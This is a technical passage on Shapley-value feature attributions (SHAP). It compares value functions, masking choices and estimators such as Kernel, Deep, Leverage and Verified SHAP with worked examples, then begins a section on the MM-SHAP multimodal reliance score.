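| How the hidden feature is filled in | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
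|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To agree with the feature present | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Independently | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Every axiom holds in both games, so an analyst can't use the axioms to choose between the rows. The attributions sum to 1/2 in each row. In the first game, the features have the same effect on every coalition, so they get equal amounts. In the second game, the second feature is a null player, so it gets zero. Additivity also holds, because under either method the game for a sum of two models is the sum of their games.

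The first row satisfies the null player axiom, even though the model ignores a feature that gets 1/4. The axiom applies to the game $v$, not to the model $f$, and in that game the second feature raises the output from 1/2 to 1 if it arrives first. The row does violate a property that Sundararajan and Najmi define for $f$ itself, called Dummy, which requires that a feature that never changes the model's output gets zero. *Null importance* (2026) makes the general point that the meaning of a zero attribution depends entirely on the value function.

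If the model is replaced with one that returns $x_2$, the output stays the same for every data point. The attributions in the first row stay at 1/4 each, while those in the second row become 0 and 1/2. Much of the dispute over value functions is about whether an explanation should change in a case like this.

### Conditional, interventional and single-baseline games

The first row uses the *conditional* value function,

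$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big],$$

where $x_S$ stands for the explained input's values for the features in $S$. The second row uses the *interventional* value function, also called marginal:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big].$$

Here $\bar S$ is the set of hidden features, whose values come from the data regardless of $x_S$. A third option fills every gap from one fixed reference input $x'$, the baseline:

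$$v(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S}).$$

In the example, the baseline (0, 0) gives the first feature a Shapley value of 1 and the second a value of 0. The baseline (1, 1) gives both features 0 because it is identical to the input. Averaging over these two equally likely baselines gives 1/2 and 0, the interventional result. In general, interventional Shapley values are single-baseline values averaged over baselines drawn from the data. Sundararajan and Najmi also prove that the conditional and interventional games are the same when the features are independent.

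Some methods draw each hidden feature separately instead of taking them all from the same data point. This can change even the total to be divided among the features. For the product $x_1x_2$, with the features again always equal, the average output is 1/2 on real data but 1/4 if the analyst draws the two features separately.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional expectations. But their general-purpose estimator, Kernel SHAP, assumes that features are independent and fills in missing features with values from the training data, so it computes interventional values. Tree SHAP, a faster algorithm for models made of decision trees, originally estimated its expectations from the number of training examples in each branch. When Sundararajan and Najmi asked Lundberg which distribution this implied, he answered "the distribution generated by the tree". According to *Semiparametric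 Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of Tree SHAP use the interventional value function by default. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) calls the interventional function the most common one and cites Lundberg and Lee for it, although their definition was conditional.

### Baseline Shapley

Sundararajan and Najmi argue that this variety makes the uniqueness result "meaningless" for explaining models, though they acknowledge it still holds for each game.

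They also had practical complaints about conditional values. They trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients, and the fitted model used only three of the ten features. The conditional method still gave nonzero attributions to the other seven. The method also did poorly when they estimated the expectations directly from the training data. If no other patient shares any of the explained patient's exact values, the first feature added is enough to identify the patient, so it gets the whole difference. Averaging over all orders then gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model does. A tiny amount of noise in the data was enough to cause this. Treating nearby values as equal helps, but they found no clear way to decide how close the values should be. The equal attributions come from the way the expectations were estimated, though, and a better model of the data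 could avoid them.

Their claim that conditional values violate additivity is weaker. In their example, a feature $y$ gets 22.5 when the model is $y^2$ and nothing when the model is $x$, but 13.25 when the model is $y^2+x$. The first two values come from treating each model as having only one feature. If both features are players for every model, $y$ gets 11.25 from $y^2$ and 2 from $x$, which add up to 13.25, so additivity fails only because the players change. This can still mislead someone who explains each tree of an ensemble using only the features in that tree.

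Sundararajan and Najmi propose using the single-baseline game and call the result Baseline Shapley. They prove that it is the only method with certain properties, which they state for the model $f$ instead of the game. Three are versions of the linearity, symmetry and null player axioms. *Affine scale invariance* means that an attribution doesn't depend on a feature's units, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit. *Demand monotonicity* means that if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its attribution. The result also requires efficiency, since doubling every attribution would preserve the other five properties. They treat efficiency as part of the problem's definition.

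Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input, becomes the unique method if *proportionality* replaces demand monotonicity. Proportionality requires the attributions to be in proportion to the inputs when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. For $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at (5, 1), Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, while Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46.

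The uniqueness result for Baseline Shapley also takes the baseline as given, so the user must still choose one. Sundararajan and Najmi see this as useful flexibility. To explain a refused loan, for example, an analyst could pick a baseline with the applicant's own age. Age would then get an attribution of zero, and the explanation would cover only things the applicant can change. They admit that in other situations no baseline stands out.

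### Should the hidden features be realistic?

Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional function on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's true features from the numbers entered into the program. A person's age may affect their income, but typing a different age into the program does not change the income field. The inputs are the causes of the output, and the effect of setting some of them is the average output when the rest keep their usual joint distribution. The argument does not require knowing how the features affect one another in the world. Janzing and colleagues conclude that Lundberg and Lee's approximation was right and their definition wrong, and they want to stop others from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation.

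Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, had set out to make that improvement. They wanted $v(S)$ to be the best guess at the prediction given only the features in $S$, and the conditional expectation is the best guess in the sense that it minimises the expected squared error. They extended Kernel SHAP to dependent features and reported more accurate results in simulations, even for linear models. But they measured accuracy against the conditional Shapley values, so anyone who rejects the conditional definition has no reason to be persuaded by these results.

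Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, offer evidence that doesn't depend on that definition. Their main objection is that interventional games combine parts of different data points into inputs unlike any in the training data, and the model's behaviour on such inputs may be arbitrary. To test this, they generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99% of them, all the features clustered around the same value. In the other 1%, the first five features clustered around the opposite value. A model learned to detect these outliers with perfect accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest attributions to the five deviant features.

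The interventional explanations failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when the data had very little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional explanations failed far less often. Splicing caused the interventional failures, because mixing features from two ordinary points can create an outlier. This is strong evidence about a model whose task is to detect unusual combinations, but weaker evidence about models that behave smoothly on unfamiliar inputs.

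In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict income from census data, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made identical predictions for 98.5% of the data. The interventional attribution for sex, averaged over the dataset, fell to zero in the second network, while the conditional attributions were similar for both. This is a realistic version of swapping $x_1$ for $x_2$. The interventional zero correctly describes which inputs the second network uses, but it would mislead an auditor checking whether the network's decisions still correlate with sex.

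Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) conclude in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the top features to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the output changes when the feature is set to its average.

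Conditional values did better in their other experiment. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the others. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40, because these values also give credit to genes the model dropped. Someone choosing genes to test in a laboratory would want those dropped genes included. Chen and colleagues point out that an analyst can get a similar benefit from interventional values by fitting a model that spreads its weight over correlated genes.

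Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, reject both options and call the choice a "catch-22". They share the objection to unrealistic inputs, and they object to conditional values because the results depend on which redundant features the analyst lists. In the ignored-feature example, adding a third feature that always equals the other two reduces each conditional attribution from 1/4 to 1/6, and with ten identical features each gets 1/20, even though the model stays the same. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a copy can also affect unrelated features, because it changes how often they arrive before or after the duplicated information. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore report different numbers for a sensitive feature because only one of them included a proxy for it.

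*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses causal knowledge to fill in the hidden features with the values they would take if someone set the known ones in the real world. If two features are correlated only through a common cause, setting one doesn't change the other, and the result equals the interventional Shapley values. If the two features influence each other, the result equals the conditional Shapley values. The analyst has to know which case applies.

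Chen and colleagues are right that the two functions answer different questions, and the ignored-feature example shows this without any experiment. Frye's and Kumar's objections still matter after an analyst has chosen a question, because each method can give poor answers even to the question it is meant for.

### Hiding words and image patches

An analyst working with tabular data can draw replacement values from other rows. But replacing a word with a random word from another document usually produces nonsense, so most methods for text and images use a fixed replacement. Parcalabescu and Frank use mask tokens and black patches, so they are in effect computing Shapley values for a single-baseline game.

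Every replacement has side effects. A black square, for example, is a visible pattern. Sarpong and Commey consider an all-zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average image, but *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) warns that averages also add artificial signals, such as grey dots. In text, replacing a word with whitespace can leave an ordinary sentence with a different meaning. When "The film was not good" becomes "The film was good", the model's output reflects the new sentence rather than the absence of information about a word.

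A mask token seems more neutral, and the paper on prompt sensitivity uses one for that reason, stating that it removes a word's meaning without producing unfamiliar inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives reason to doubt that this holds for every model. Its model learned to predict masked tokens at every position, so for that model the mask token means "no information here". Most large language models are autoregressive, meaning they learn to predict the next token from the ones before it. They are not trained to predict masked tokens, and zeroed embeddings or padding tokens are unfamiliar inputs for them. So, presumably, is a mask token that a model has never seen used as a blank.

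How much this matters in practice is unclear. *SyntaxShap* (2024) compared two ways of removing unimportant tokens when testing explanations: blocking attention to them and replacing them with random tokens. The choice made little difference for Mistral 7B. For GPT-2, random tokens gave slightly lower faithfulness scores but didn't change the ranking of the explanation methods. The comparison varied the removal method only in the test, so it doesn't show that attributions computed with different masks would agree.

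Sometimes the best unit to hide is larger than a token. *TabSHAP* (2026) explains language models that classify table rows written as text. Deleting only the "5" from "Age: 50" would leave an invalid age of 0, so the method deletes the whole entry. It also uses an unusual output, the similarity between the model's class probabilities for a coalition and those for the full input. A positive attribution therefore means the feature helps reproduce the prediction, but does not show which class the feature favours.

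Even a standard classifier offers a choice of output. Its final layer produces logits, unbounded numbers that the model then converts to probabilities. With two classes, the difference between the logits is the log odds. Frye and colleagues explain probabilities, Chen and colleagues measure log odds in their loan experiment, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* attributes a logit. The following invented game shows that the choice can reverse the sign of an attribution:

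| Output | none | A | B | both | $\phi_A$ | $\phi_B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| Probability | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.993 | 0.953 | 0.095 | 0.357 |

Part A adds 1 to the log odds if it comes first and subtracts 2 if it comes second, so its average is negative. In probability, its average is positive, because a large change in log odds near certainty is a small change in probability. A raises the probability by 0.23 if it comes first and lowers it by only 0.04 if it comes second. Both rows describe the same model with the same masking, and the axioms hold in both.

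### An audit with analysts

These differences might matter little to the people who use the explanations. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* with eight value functions. Five were the conditional function, the interventional function, a version of the interventional function that draws each feature separately, a single baseline of zeros, and a single baseline of averages. Of the other three, one drew replacements uniformly from a range, one drew them from counterfactual cases with a different outcome, and one drew them from data points whose predictions fell in a chosen range.

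The study used five datasets on health, credit, income and payment fraud, with two types of model. In 3,735 case reviews, 37 participants decided whether a case was risky. Only five were professional fraud analysts. Each review showed the model's risk score and, except in a control condition, the four largest attributions with short verbal reasons. The participants didn't know which value function they were seeing, and the display format was the same for all of them.

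No value function had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The odds of a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds without an explanation. The standard errors were mostly around 0.2, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The odds of reporting higher confidence, however, were 1.58 times as high with conditional explanations, 1.55 with counterfactual ones and 1.49 with a baseline of averages. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk that explanations make people trust a model more without helping them decide.

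Participants found the version that draws each feature separately the clearest, with odds of a "clear" rating 1.52 times the average. The zero baseline was the least clear, with odds 0.57 times the average. But drawing features separately produces some of the least realistic inputs, and the zero baseline scored best on one standard test of faithfulness to the model. Common numerical measures of explanation quality did not predict higher clarity or confidence.

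To make the explanations fast and treat all value functions alike, the researchers trained neural networks to approximate the attributions. These networks identified the correct top feature 90% of the time for the zero baseline but only 63% for the conditional function. Some of the reaction to conditional explanations may therefore be due to approximation errors. The study also covered only tabular data, so its findings may not carry over to text or images.

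### What two scores must have in common

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions, which they present as a suggestion, not an established standard. Three items define the question: the model and the exact output, the unit that counts as a feature, and the baseline or reference data. Four describe the method: the value function, the way of choosing coalitions, the axioms that hold, and the approximation with its sample sizes and random seeds. The last three cover evidence: a check that the attributions depend on what the model has learned, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and a list of known problems that might apply.

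The item on axioms should specify whether each property holds for the game or for the model. Otherwise, researchers could truthfully report that their conditional attributions satisfy the null player axiom, and readers could wrongly infer that features the model ignores get zero attribution.

When two methods disagree about a prediction, Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing their value functions and baselines, and then measuring the approximation error. A disagreement is real only if it remains after these checks. Scores computed from attributions need the same checks. In the ignored-feature example, the second feature's share of the total is half with one value function and zero with the other. If two studies each reported one of these shares, a reader might conclude that their models differ, even though the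 models could be identical.

Anyone comparing two scores therefore has to state the players, the output and its scale, the masking method with its baseline or reference data, and the random variation between runs. The players can vary even within one study. For example, Parcalabescu and Frank divide an image into more patches when its caption is longer, to keep the image and caption balanced.

Two studies of neural networks may not be comparable even if their descriptions of the method match. Both could hide words with a mask token, but one model might have learned to treat the token as a blank while the other had not. Only the study of the first model would measure the effect of missing information.

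## Computing SHAP values for neural networks

Once an analyst has chosen the parts, the output and the masking rule, the Shapley values are uniquely determined. Computing them exactly is impractical for most neural networks, so papers nearly always report estimates, which may not have the properties of the exact values.

### Why exact values cost so much

The formula for a Shapley value gives a nonzero weight to the output for every coalition, so if the model is a black box, skipping even one coalition leaves every attribution uncertain. With $n$ parts there are $2^n$ coalitions, or about a billion for 30 parts. A masking rule that averages over 100 background rows needs 100 runs of the model for each coalition. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) puts the practical limit at 20 to 25 inputs.

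Knowing a model's structure makes exact SHAP values fast to compute for linear models and decision trees. For neural networks, access to the weights doesn't help in the worst case, and local accuracy shows why. Suppose that every input is 0 or 1, that the network outputs 0 or 1, and that we fill in hidden inputs with coin flips. The attributions sum to the prediction minus the base value, and the base value is the fraction of all $2^n$ inputs for which the network outputs 1. A fast way to compute the attributions would therefore also give a fast way to count those inputs.

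Computing exact SHAP values for general neural networks is #P-hard, as Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) note in *Verified SHAP*. Complexity theorists use this term for the hardest counting problems, which they believe are even harder than NP-hard problems. The result concerns the worst case, so exact values may still be easy to compute for some networks.

### Sampling orders

The simplest estimator averages marginal contributions over a random sample of orders instead of all $n!$. The contributions in any one order sum to the full change in the output, as they did in each row of the caption example, so local accuracy holds for every sample, even a single order. The null player property also holds, because a part that changes no coalition's value adds zero in every order.

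When Shapley values are estimated from a sample of orders, symmetry holds only on average. In van Batenburg's two-part game, a single order gives (1, 2) or (2, 1), while the Shapley values are (1.5, 1.5). A sample of 100 orders will usually contain an unequal number of each, so the two identical parts will get slightly different attributions. Consistency can also fail if an analyst compares two models using different orders. Using the same orders for both prevents this, because each attribution then averages marginal contributions over the same orders in both models.

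Local accuracy depends on using each sampled order for all the parts. The earlier Shapley sampling values, as Lundberg and Lee describe them, use a separate sample for each part. If T1's sample is the order (I, T1, T2), T2's is (T1, T2, I) and the image's is (T1, I, T2), the estimates are 0.6, 0 and 0.7. They sum to 1.3, more than twice the correct total. The estimates would be right only when averaged over many samples.

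Random background rows cause a similar problem. If each feature order uses one row to fill in the hidden features, that order's steps start from the model's output for that row. The attributions then sum to the prediction minus the average output for the sampled rows. This average may differ from the base value for the whole dataset.

The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. T1's contributions in the caption example vary between 0 and 0.6, so 100 orders give a typical error of about 0.027 on an attribution of 0.267, and halving that error takes 400 orders. When the output is a probability, every marginal contribution lies between −1 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives a general guarantee: about 2,950 orders put a given attribution within 0.05 of its true value with 95% probability. The number of orders needed doesn't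 grow with the number of parts, but each order takes roughly one run of the model per part.

### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP turns the problem into a regression. It looks for the additive explanation model that best fits the outputs for different coalitions, as LIME does, but with weights chosen so that the best fit is the Shapley values. Theorem 2 of Lundberg and Lee's paper gives the weights. For an input with all its $M$ parts present, the Shapley values minimise

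$$\sum_{S}\pi(|S|)\Big[f_x(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big]^2,\qquad \pi(s)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)},$$

where the sum runs over all coalitions and there is no penalty for complexity. With four parts, the weights are:

| Parts present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of coalitions | 1 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Weight of each | ∞ | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | ∞ |

For example, when two parts are present, the formula gives 3/(6·2·2) = 1/8. Unlike in LIME, a nearly empty coalition counts as much as a nearly full one. Because the empty and full coalitions have infinite weights, the fit must be exact for both. This forces $\phi_0$ to equal the base value and the attributions to sum to the prediction minus the base value.

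The caption example shows how a regression can produce an average over orders. With three parts, the six coalitions between empty and full all have weight 1/3. Because the attributions must sum to 0.6, the fit for a pair of parts depends only on the attribution of the third. The regression therefore fits each attribution to two values, what the part adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes last. These are 0 and 0.5 for T1, 0 and −0.1 for T2, and 0.1 and 0.6 for the image. Their averages are 0.25, −0.05 and 0.35, which sum to 0.55. Least squares splits the missing 0.05 equally, adding 1/60 to each average, which gives 4/15, −1/30 and 11/30.

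Van Batenburg gives a similar, full proof for any number of parts. He replaces the infinite weights with two constraints, uses them to eliminate $\phi_0$ and one attribution, and solves the ordinary regression that remains. Lundberg and Lee discovered a precedent for the result in econometrics while preparing their paper.

The theorem alone doesn't save any work, because the regression includes all $2^M$ coalitions. Kernel SHAP saves work by fitting the regression to only a sample of them. It still imposes the base value and local accuracy in every run, but the other properties hold only in the limit, as the sample comes to represent all the coalitions.

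Before then, even the null player property can fail. Take a game in which the output rises by 1 when A and B are both present, and C does nothing. The Shapley values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. If the sample contains only the coalitions {A} and {B}, which both have value 0, the regression sets the attributions of A and B to 0. The total must be 1, so C gets all of it. Adding the complements {B, C} and {A, C} to the sample happens to restore the correct answer. A real analysis would use far more coalitions, but the example shows that an estimator that enforces the total can assign missing credit to a feature that does nothing.

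Kernel SHAP's regression uses its samples efficiently. Lundberg and Lee explained predictions of two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used three out of 100, and repeated each estimate 200 times. Kernel SHAP needed fewer runs of the model to reach a given accuracy than sampling separately for each feature did. The advantage was larger when they added a lasso penalty, which pushes small attributions to zero. But Theorem 2 requires a regression without a penalty, and Ancona and colleagues point out that the lasso introduces a bias. With the penalty, a feature whose attribution is zero may still have a nonzero Shapley value.

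Newer estimators change the sampling or add a correction. Musco and Witter introduced Leverage SHAP in 2025. It keeps the regression but samples coalitions according to their leverage, which measures how strongly each one can influence the fit. With $M$ parts in total, a coalition of $s$ parts has leverage $1/\binom{M}{s}$, so every size is equally likely to be drawn. With four parts, for example, coalitions of one, two and three parts have leverage 1/4, 1/6 and 1/4. The method's proven accuracy guarantee is probabilistic, since an unlucky sample is always possible.

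Tree MSR, also from 2025, relies on additivity. It fits a tree-based model to the sampled outputs, computes that model's Shapley values exactly, and estimates the Shapley values of the remaining error by sampling. Linear MSR does the same with a linear model.

### Deep SHAP

Deep SHAP uses the structure of the network to avoid running it on thousands of coalitions. It computes Shapley values for each small component, such as a linear layer or an activation function, and combines them by working backwards from the output.

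For an input $y_i$ that feeds a hidden unit $h_j$, the method defines a multiplier, the attribution per unit of difference from the expected value:

$$m_{y_i\to h_j}=\frac{\phi_i(h_j)}{y_i-\mathbb{E}[y_i]}.$$

It defines the multiplier from $h_j$ to the output $f$ in the same way, and then applies a chain rule like the one for derivatives:

$$m_{y_i\to f}=\sum_j m_{y_i\to h_j}\,m_{h_j\to f},\qquad \phi_i(f)\approx m_{y_i\to f}\,(y_i-\mathbb{E}[y_i]).$$

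SHAP values are easy to find for a network's components. A linear layer's values come from its coefficients, and if an activation function has one input, that input gets all the credit. For max pooling, which returns the largest of its inputs, Lundberg and Lee give an algorithm whose running time grows with the square of the number of inputs.

The errors arise when the components are combined. As Ancona and colleagues note, the chain rule doesn't hold in general for Shapley values. A Shapley value depends on the whole network's output for every coalition, but the multipliers use only each component's values at the input and at the reference. The method is exact for a linear network. In other networks, it treats each nonlinear component as a straight line between those two points.

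A small invented network shows what this can cost. ReLU is an activation function that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Let the network be

$$f(a,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-2b),$$

with (1, 1) as the input and (0, 0) as the baseline. The output is 0 with neither input, 1 with $a$ alone, 0 with $b$ alone and 1 with both. Input $b$ changes nothing in any coalition, so the Shapley values are 1 and 0.

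Deep SHAP gives a different answer. The sum inside the first ReLU goes from −1 to 1 and the ReLU's output goes from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1/2, and $a$ and $b$ get 1/2 each. The second ReLU returns 0 at both the baseline and the input, so its multiplier is zero and it adds nothing to either score. The scores correctly sum to 1, but a null player receives half the credit.

Deep SHAP also violates symmetry. Adding $b$ to the network's output makes the two inputs interchangeable, but Deep SHAP gives them 1/2 and 3/2. It violates consistency as well. For a network that returns $a$, it gives 1 and 0, although this network has the same output for every coalition as the original. Input $b$ therefore has the same marginal contributions in both networks but a higher attribution in the original, because the layers are wired differently.

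Ancona and colleagues proposed a compromise that groups coalitions by size. Their method passes the mean and variance of a random coalition's inputs through the layers instead of running the network on each coalition. The number of passes grows polynomially with the number of inputs, and they reported that the method approximated Shapley values better than existing attribution methods did.

### Provable bounds on exact values

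Verified SHAP computes, for each feature, an interval that is certain to contain its exact Shapley value. It uses a technique from neural network verification, where researchers try to prove statements about a network's output for whole ranges of inputs.

The method divides the coalitions that part $i$ could join into groups, which Boetius and colleagues call branches. A branch consists of all coalitions that include certain parts and exclude certain others. If it fixes $s$ parts in this way and includes $r$ of them, the Shapley weights of its coalitions sum to

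$$\Lambda=\frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}},$$

so there is no need to list the coalitions. The method then finds a lower and an upper limit on what part $i$ can add anywhere in the branch. Multiplying these limits by the branch's weight, and adding up over all branches, gives a lower and an upper bound on the Shapley value.

In the caption example, the coalitions that T1 can join form two branches, one without the image and one with it, each with a weight of 1/2. T1 always adds 0 without the image and between 0.5 and 0.6 with it, so its Shapley value must lie between 0.25 and 0.3. Splitting the second branch by whether T2 is present leaves one coalition in each half. T1 adds 0.6 to the coalition without T2, which has a weight of 1/6, and 0.5 to the coalition with T2, which has a weight of 1/3, so its Shapley value is exactly 4/15.

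To bound a large branch, the method lets the presence of each undecided part take any value between 0 and 1 and computes the range of values each layer could produce. These ranges are usually wider than necessary, and splitting the branches narrows them. For a linear model, the first interval is exact. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so the method can stop early if each branch soon falls within a single linear piece. In the worst case, it still has to split until every coalition has its own branch.

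Boetius and colleagues tested the method on a graphics card with 48 GB of memory. For tabular data, they filled in hidden features from 100 background rows and limited each run to 600 seconds. The networks were small. Those in the table below had either one hidden layer of 8 neurons (German and Mushroom) or two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. "Within 10%" means every attribution's interval extends at most 10% of the network's output on either side of its midpoint. Times are medians over ten inputs, and a dash means the run reached the time limit or ran out of memory.

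| Dataset | Inputs | All coalitions | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | – | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Auto | 25 | – | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Breast cancer | 30 | – | 49 s | 322 s | – |
| Annealing | 38 | – | 269 s | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 s | – | – |

Going through all the coalitions was faster than Verified SHAP for up to 20 inputs, but ran out of memory above that. Verified SHAP found exact values for up to 25 inputs. For three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 inputs, it couldn't reach even the 10% level. Whether a run will succeed is fairly predictable from the initial intervals, because wide ones usually mean the method will need many branches.

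When there are many inputs, intervals at the 10% level could be too wide to settle most of the ranking. If 60 inputs contributed equally to an output, for example, each would account for under 2% of it. The intervals can still show that one input dominates.

In the most striking case, the method found the exact values in 34 seconds for a small convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits. Dividing the image into 64 patches gives more than $10^{19}$ coalitions, but the output stayed constant across huge groups of them, which made the exact computation possible. The baseline of zero for hidden patches probably helped, since a digit image is mostly black already and blacking out an empty patch changes nothing.

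Network size was less of an obstacle than the number of inputs. On the Mushroom data, running time grew only linearly with the number of parameters, for networks with a single hidden layer of up to 32,768 neurons. The activation function mattered more. Computing exact values took 25 seconds for a ReLU network and 670 seconds for a similar one with the smoother tanh function. None of the networks was a transformer, so the results provide little evidence of how the method would perform on a language model.

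The exact values can also be used to check the estimators on neural networks with more inputs than before. Leverage SHAP had a lower average error than Kernel SHAP, and Linear MSR performed about as well as Leverage SHAP. Tree MSR's accuracy varied widely between datasets. A single run of an estimator was much faster than Verified SHAP but gave no indication of its error. Repeating Kernel SHAP 100 times to measure its variation took 346 seconds on the Mushroom data, while computing the exact values took 25 seconds.

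### How far repeated runs disagree

Most users run an estimator once and look at the few features with the largest attributions. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured explanation multiplicity, their term for changes in this list from run to run. They used four tabular datasets with 8 to 16 features and five types of model. They kept the model and the input fixed, ran the explainer five times with 100 background rows each time, and compared every pair of runs.

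The model rated one loan applicant a bad risk with 94% probability. In one run, the three most important features were credit amount, existing credits and loan length. In another, they were savings, checking account status and credit history. The attribution for credit amount ranged from 0.018 to 0.088 over the five runs. This applicant was an extreme case. For the typical applicant in that dataset, three features each appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

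Disagreement between runs was nevertheless common. For FT-Transformer, a transformer for tabular data, with randomly drawn background rows, two runs disagreed on which features made up the top three in 24% to 30% of comparisons on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, a credit-scoring dataset called Give Me Some Credit, they disagreed on the top three in 49% of comparisons and on the most important feature in 43%. On the German and diabetes datasets, the most important feature changed in only 4% to 6% of comparisons.

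The attributions moved much less than the rankings. Hwang and colleagues also measured the ordinary distance between two lists of attributions and compared it with the distance between randomly generated lists. With 100 background rows, almost no pair of runs was farther apart than the random lists. A check based on distance alone would therefore have made the explanations look stable, even though small changes can reorder features whose attributions are close together. High confidence in the prediction didn't guarantee a stable ranking.

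To compare sources of disagreement, the researchers also retrained the models with different random seeds while keeping the explainer's settings fixed. Retraining generally caused more disagreement than rerunning the explainer on the two small datasets, which had under 1,000 rows each. Rerunning the explainer caused more on the two large datasets, which had about 45,000 rows each.

Rerunning the explainer can change both the background rows and the sampled coalitions, and the study only partly separated their effects. Kernel SHAP could use up to 1,024 coalitions, enough to cover every coalition of ten or fewer features, so on three of the datasets the disagreement should come from the background rows. Consistent with this, it fell from 49% to 19% on Give Me Some Credit when the background grew from 100 to 1,600 rows, and it vanished on the diabetes data when the explainer used all 313 training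 rows. The German data has 16 features and therefore 65,536 coalitions. Even with all 790 training rows as background, the top three features differed in about 9% to 13% of comparisons, presumably because of coalition sampling.

Runs disagreed even more often on a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, where the estimator kept only ten nonzero attributions. The top three features differed in 78% to 84% of comparisons, although the experiment doesn't show whether the number of features was the cause. The sets of nonzero features also overlapped poorly, so a zero attribution in one run was weak evidence that the feature had no effect.

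Using cluster centres as the background makes results consistent across runs, but they differ somewhat from those computed with the full training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed in 89% of comparisons with the full-data results, against 6% when the background was randomly drawn rows. Summarising the background changes the value function, so the estimates converge to the Shapley values of a different game.

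Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of several runs instead of a single result. This can be slow, since one run over the 9,000 test cases of Give Me Some Credit took about 24 hours on a graphics card. The spread also reflects only random error, so it would not expose the error in the earlier example, where Deep SHAP with a fixed baseline would give the null player 1/2 every time.

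### Guarantees by estimator

In the table below, "exact" means that a property holds in every run when the value function and its background data are fixed. "On average" means that it holds for the mean over all possible samples, and "in the limit" means that it holds as the sample grows. Kernel SHAP and Leverage SHAP are run without a penalty, and Deep SHAP uses a single baseline. For a Verified SHAP run that stops early, the entries describe the midpoints of the intervals.

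| Estimator | Local accuracy | Null player | Symmetry | Consistency | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All coalitions | exact | exact | exact | exact | no error |
| Orders shared by all parts | exact | exact | on average | on average; exact if the models share orders | probabilistic |
| Separate orders for each part | on average | exact | on average | on average; exact if the models share orders | probabilistic |
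| Kernel SHAP | exact | in the limit | in the limit | in the limit | none from Theorem 2 |
| Leverage SHAP | exact | in the limit | in the limit | in the limit | probabilistic |
| Deep SHAP | exact | none | none | none | none |
| Verified SHAP, stopped early | none | none | none | none | certain |
| Verified SHAP, finished | exact | exact | exact | exact | no error |

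## MM-SHAP, a score for how far a model relies on text or images

A model that answers questions about pictures can often do well without using the pictures. If "two" was the most common answer to "How many...?" questions in its training data, it can answer "two" every time and often be right. Researchers call it unimodal collapse when a model accepts several kinds of input, or modalities, but its answers depend on only one. Parcalabescu and Frank designed MM-SHAP to detect this. The score gives a model's reliance on text and on images as two percentages that add up to 100. They justify it by the properties of the Shapley value, but several of those properties no longer hold after the conversion to percentages.

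### The case against accuracy

Earlier tests removed the image, or swapped it for another, and measured how far accuracy fell. The importance of the image is then

$$V=\mathrm{Acc}(\text{image and text})-\mathrm{Acc}(\text{text alone}).$$

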